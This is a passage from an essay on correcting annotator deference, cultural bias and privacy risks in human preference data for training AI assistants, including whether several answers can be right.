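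It is also unclear whether the changes were improvements. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who rates a mild question about privacy at 20 and a dangerous one at 90 looks less consistent on this measure than someone who rates both at 90. This may partly explain why the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering produces better reward models.

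Consistency is also a poor guide to deference. An annotator who approves every confident answer is perfectly consistent, while one who usually defers but occasionally objects looks unreliable. Dropping inconsistent annotators could therefore make the pool more deferential. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in consistency checks, which can't detect annotators who interpret a word like "helpful" differently from others but do so consistently.

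### Correcting by country or by person

Subtracting the same amount from the bias of every annotator in a more deferential country would misjudge most of them. In the 21-country study of offensive comments, country and region accounted for about a twelfth of the variation between people. If the same is true of the preference for assertiveness, subtracting each country's average instead of the overall average would reduce the typical error for an individual by only about 4%.

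Suppose one country's average bias is 0.3 standard deviations above the overall average, and individual biases follow a bell curve. About three-quarters of the country's annotators would differ from its average by more than 0.3 standard deviations. For about 44% of all its annotators, the country's average would be a worse estimate of their bias than the overall average.

More detailed categories may not help much either. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when they allowed the traits to interact. Traits could never have explained all the variance, because most of it came from differences between prompts, but these figures give little support for guessing a person's judgments from their traits.

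Individual bias terms describe people much better than a single shared term. In the simulated data, one group of annotators disliked a feature that the others favored. Ferrara and colleagues predicted that group's choices no better than chance with the shared term, but about 69% correctly with individual terms, which is close to the best possible result.

This extra accuracy hardly improved the trained model. Using 60 individual terms instead of one shared term changed the probabilities the model gave to the names by only about 0.01. The model has no information about which annotator it is answering, so it can learn only what the annotators have in common. A client who just wants a less biased model can therefore use one term for the whole pool instead of estimating each annotator's bias.

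#### Storing people's biases

Researchers still need individual estimates, because testing whether people who accept hierarchy also defer more requires linking labels to individuals. But these estimates also threaten annotators' privacy. Ferrara and colleagues closely recovered simulated annotators' biases from about 430 judgments per annotator, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. A real annotator could produce that many in a few days, and their ordinary work would become a record of how they respond to apparent authority.

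Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating annotators' identifiers and bias estimates as personal data. They also suggest that the estimates could flag biased annotators while a project is still running. This would be risky for deference, because annotators who thought they could lose work over a low score would have a reason to object to answers they believed were right. The client should keep the estimates away from anyone who decides on pay or hiring, and delete them when the analysis is finished.

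### Is deference an error or a preference?

The zero point is partly a question about values, because the client has to decide whether a liking for assertiveness deserves any weight. Coyne argues that the answer to such questions depends on which of the three roles annotators have: extending the client's judgment, providing evidence or holding authority. The evidence can concern either facts or a community's preferences. Applied to deference, these roles lead to different policies:

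| Question for annotators | Role | Should the client correct for deference? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose right? | Evidence about a fact | Yes |
| Do people here find this tone respectful? | Evidence about a community's preferences | Only if annotators hide what they really think |
| Should our assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extending the client's judgment | Yes, toward the client's own choice |
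| Should the assistant take sides in a political controversy? | Authority | No, if the annotators really represent the public |

When annotators hide their doubts about questions of fact, the client loses information. When the client wants to learn a community's preferences, the annotators' own tastes are part of what it needs to record. If people in Manila prefer a more formal assistant, a client who adjusts the data to remove that preference no longer knows what they want. But an annotator who praises formality only because the client seems to like it is deferring to the client, who should try to find out what the annotator would say freely.

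A voter who follows an expert's advice still casts a valid vote, and by the same reasoning a representative group of annotators with authority could choose to trust confident answers. But Coyne thinks a lone annotator doesn't have this authority. A group has it only if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the client consents to its decisions. People recruited through a freelance marketplace and screened for agreement with the client's researchers don't meet these conditions.

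Coyne also warns clients against claiming one role for their annotators while using them in another. A company might adjust annotators' preferences toward its own, then advertise that people in 20 countries shaped its assistant. The company would then seem to share responsibility for the assistant's behavior with people who had little control over it. Coyne's main recommendation is to divide annotation into separate questions, each with a process suited to the annotators' role. A client could ask whether an answer is true and, separately, which wording people prefer, then correct only the truth labels for deference.

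#### Is confidence just a matter of tone?

Coyne treats style mostly as the client's decision, since companies have a legitimate interest in how their models talk to customers. This works for formality and warmth, but confidence is harder to treat as style because an assistant that says "it is definitely" is also claiming that its answer is very likely to be right. If it is right only 60% of the time when it uses those words, they are misleading even if people like them. An assistant can be as formal and respectful as its users like while admitting that it isn't sure, so their preference for respect should be given more weight than their preference for certainty.

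Some choices involve both values and facts. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One annotator might put accuracy first, another might want the assistant to refer the user to a doctor, and a third might care most about reducing the user's anxiety. All three principles are reasonable, and annotators need some freedom to balance them. But Buyl and colleagues point out that a bare preference never records the reason behind it. If an annotator picks a reply that confidently tells the user they are healthy, the client can't tell from that choice whether the annotator valued reassurance or believed the model. A client that wants to correct errors without overriding values has to ask for the reason when it collects the label.

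### Can several answers be right?

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training toward a single winning answer can erase legitimate views. Its example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Someone from Sabah could reasonably give the later date. If most annotators prefer 1957, a model trained on the winning answer learns not to give 1963.

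Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged three replies to each prompt and could accept any number of them. For 79% of the prompts, at least two people agreed on more than one acceptable reply. Chua and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the whole set of acceptable answers instead of a single winner.

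In 79% of prompts, most participants accepted two or more replies, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80%. Yes-saying could also produce this result, and participants were told that there was no single correct answer. Their written reasons are better evidence. In one case, most participants' favorite reply gave practical advice about using Malay in a private company, but two of the three also accepted a reply about language and national identity. Both replies address the question, and a model could usefully offer either.

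A false statement doesn't become acceptable just because people in some culture are reluctant to challenge it, and this is the obvious objection to the argument for plural targets. Chua and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They removed factually incoherent prompts, and they say that losing answers aren't always valid. Their example works only because 1957 and 1963 are both correct dates for real events, while 1959 would be wrong from any Malaysian perspective.

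But majority acceptance can't separate these cases. If three deferential annotators each had a 65% chance of accepting a confident reply that gave the year as 1959, a majority would accept it about 72% of the time. A client who kept every widely accepted answer would then keep the error, mistaking it for diversity. Clients who want plural targets should check the facts first and use preferences only to decide among the answers that pass. The checkers need to know the local history, because a reviewer who had heard only of 1957 would reject 1963 as a mistake.
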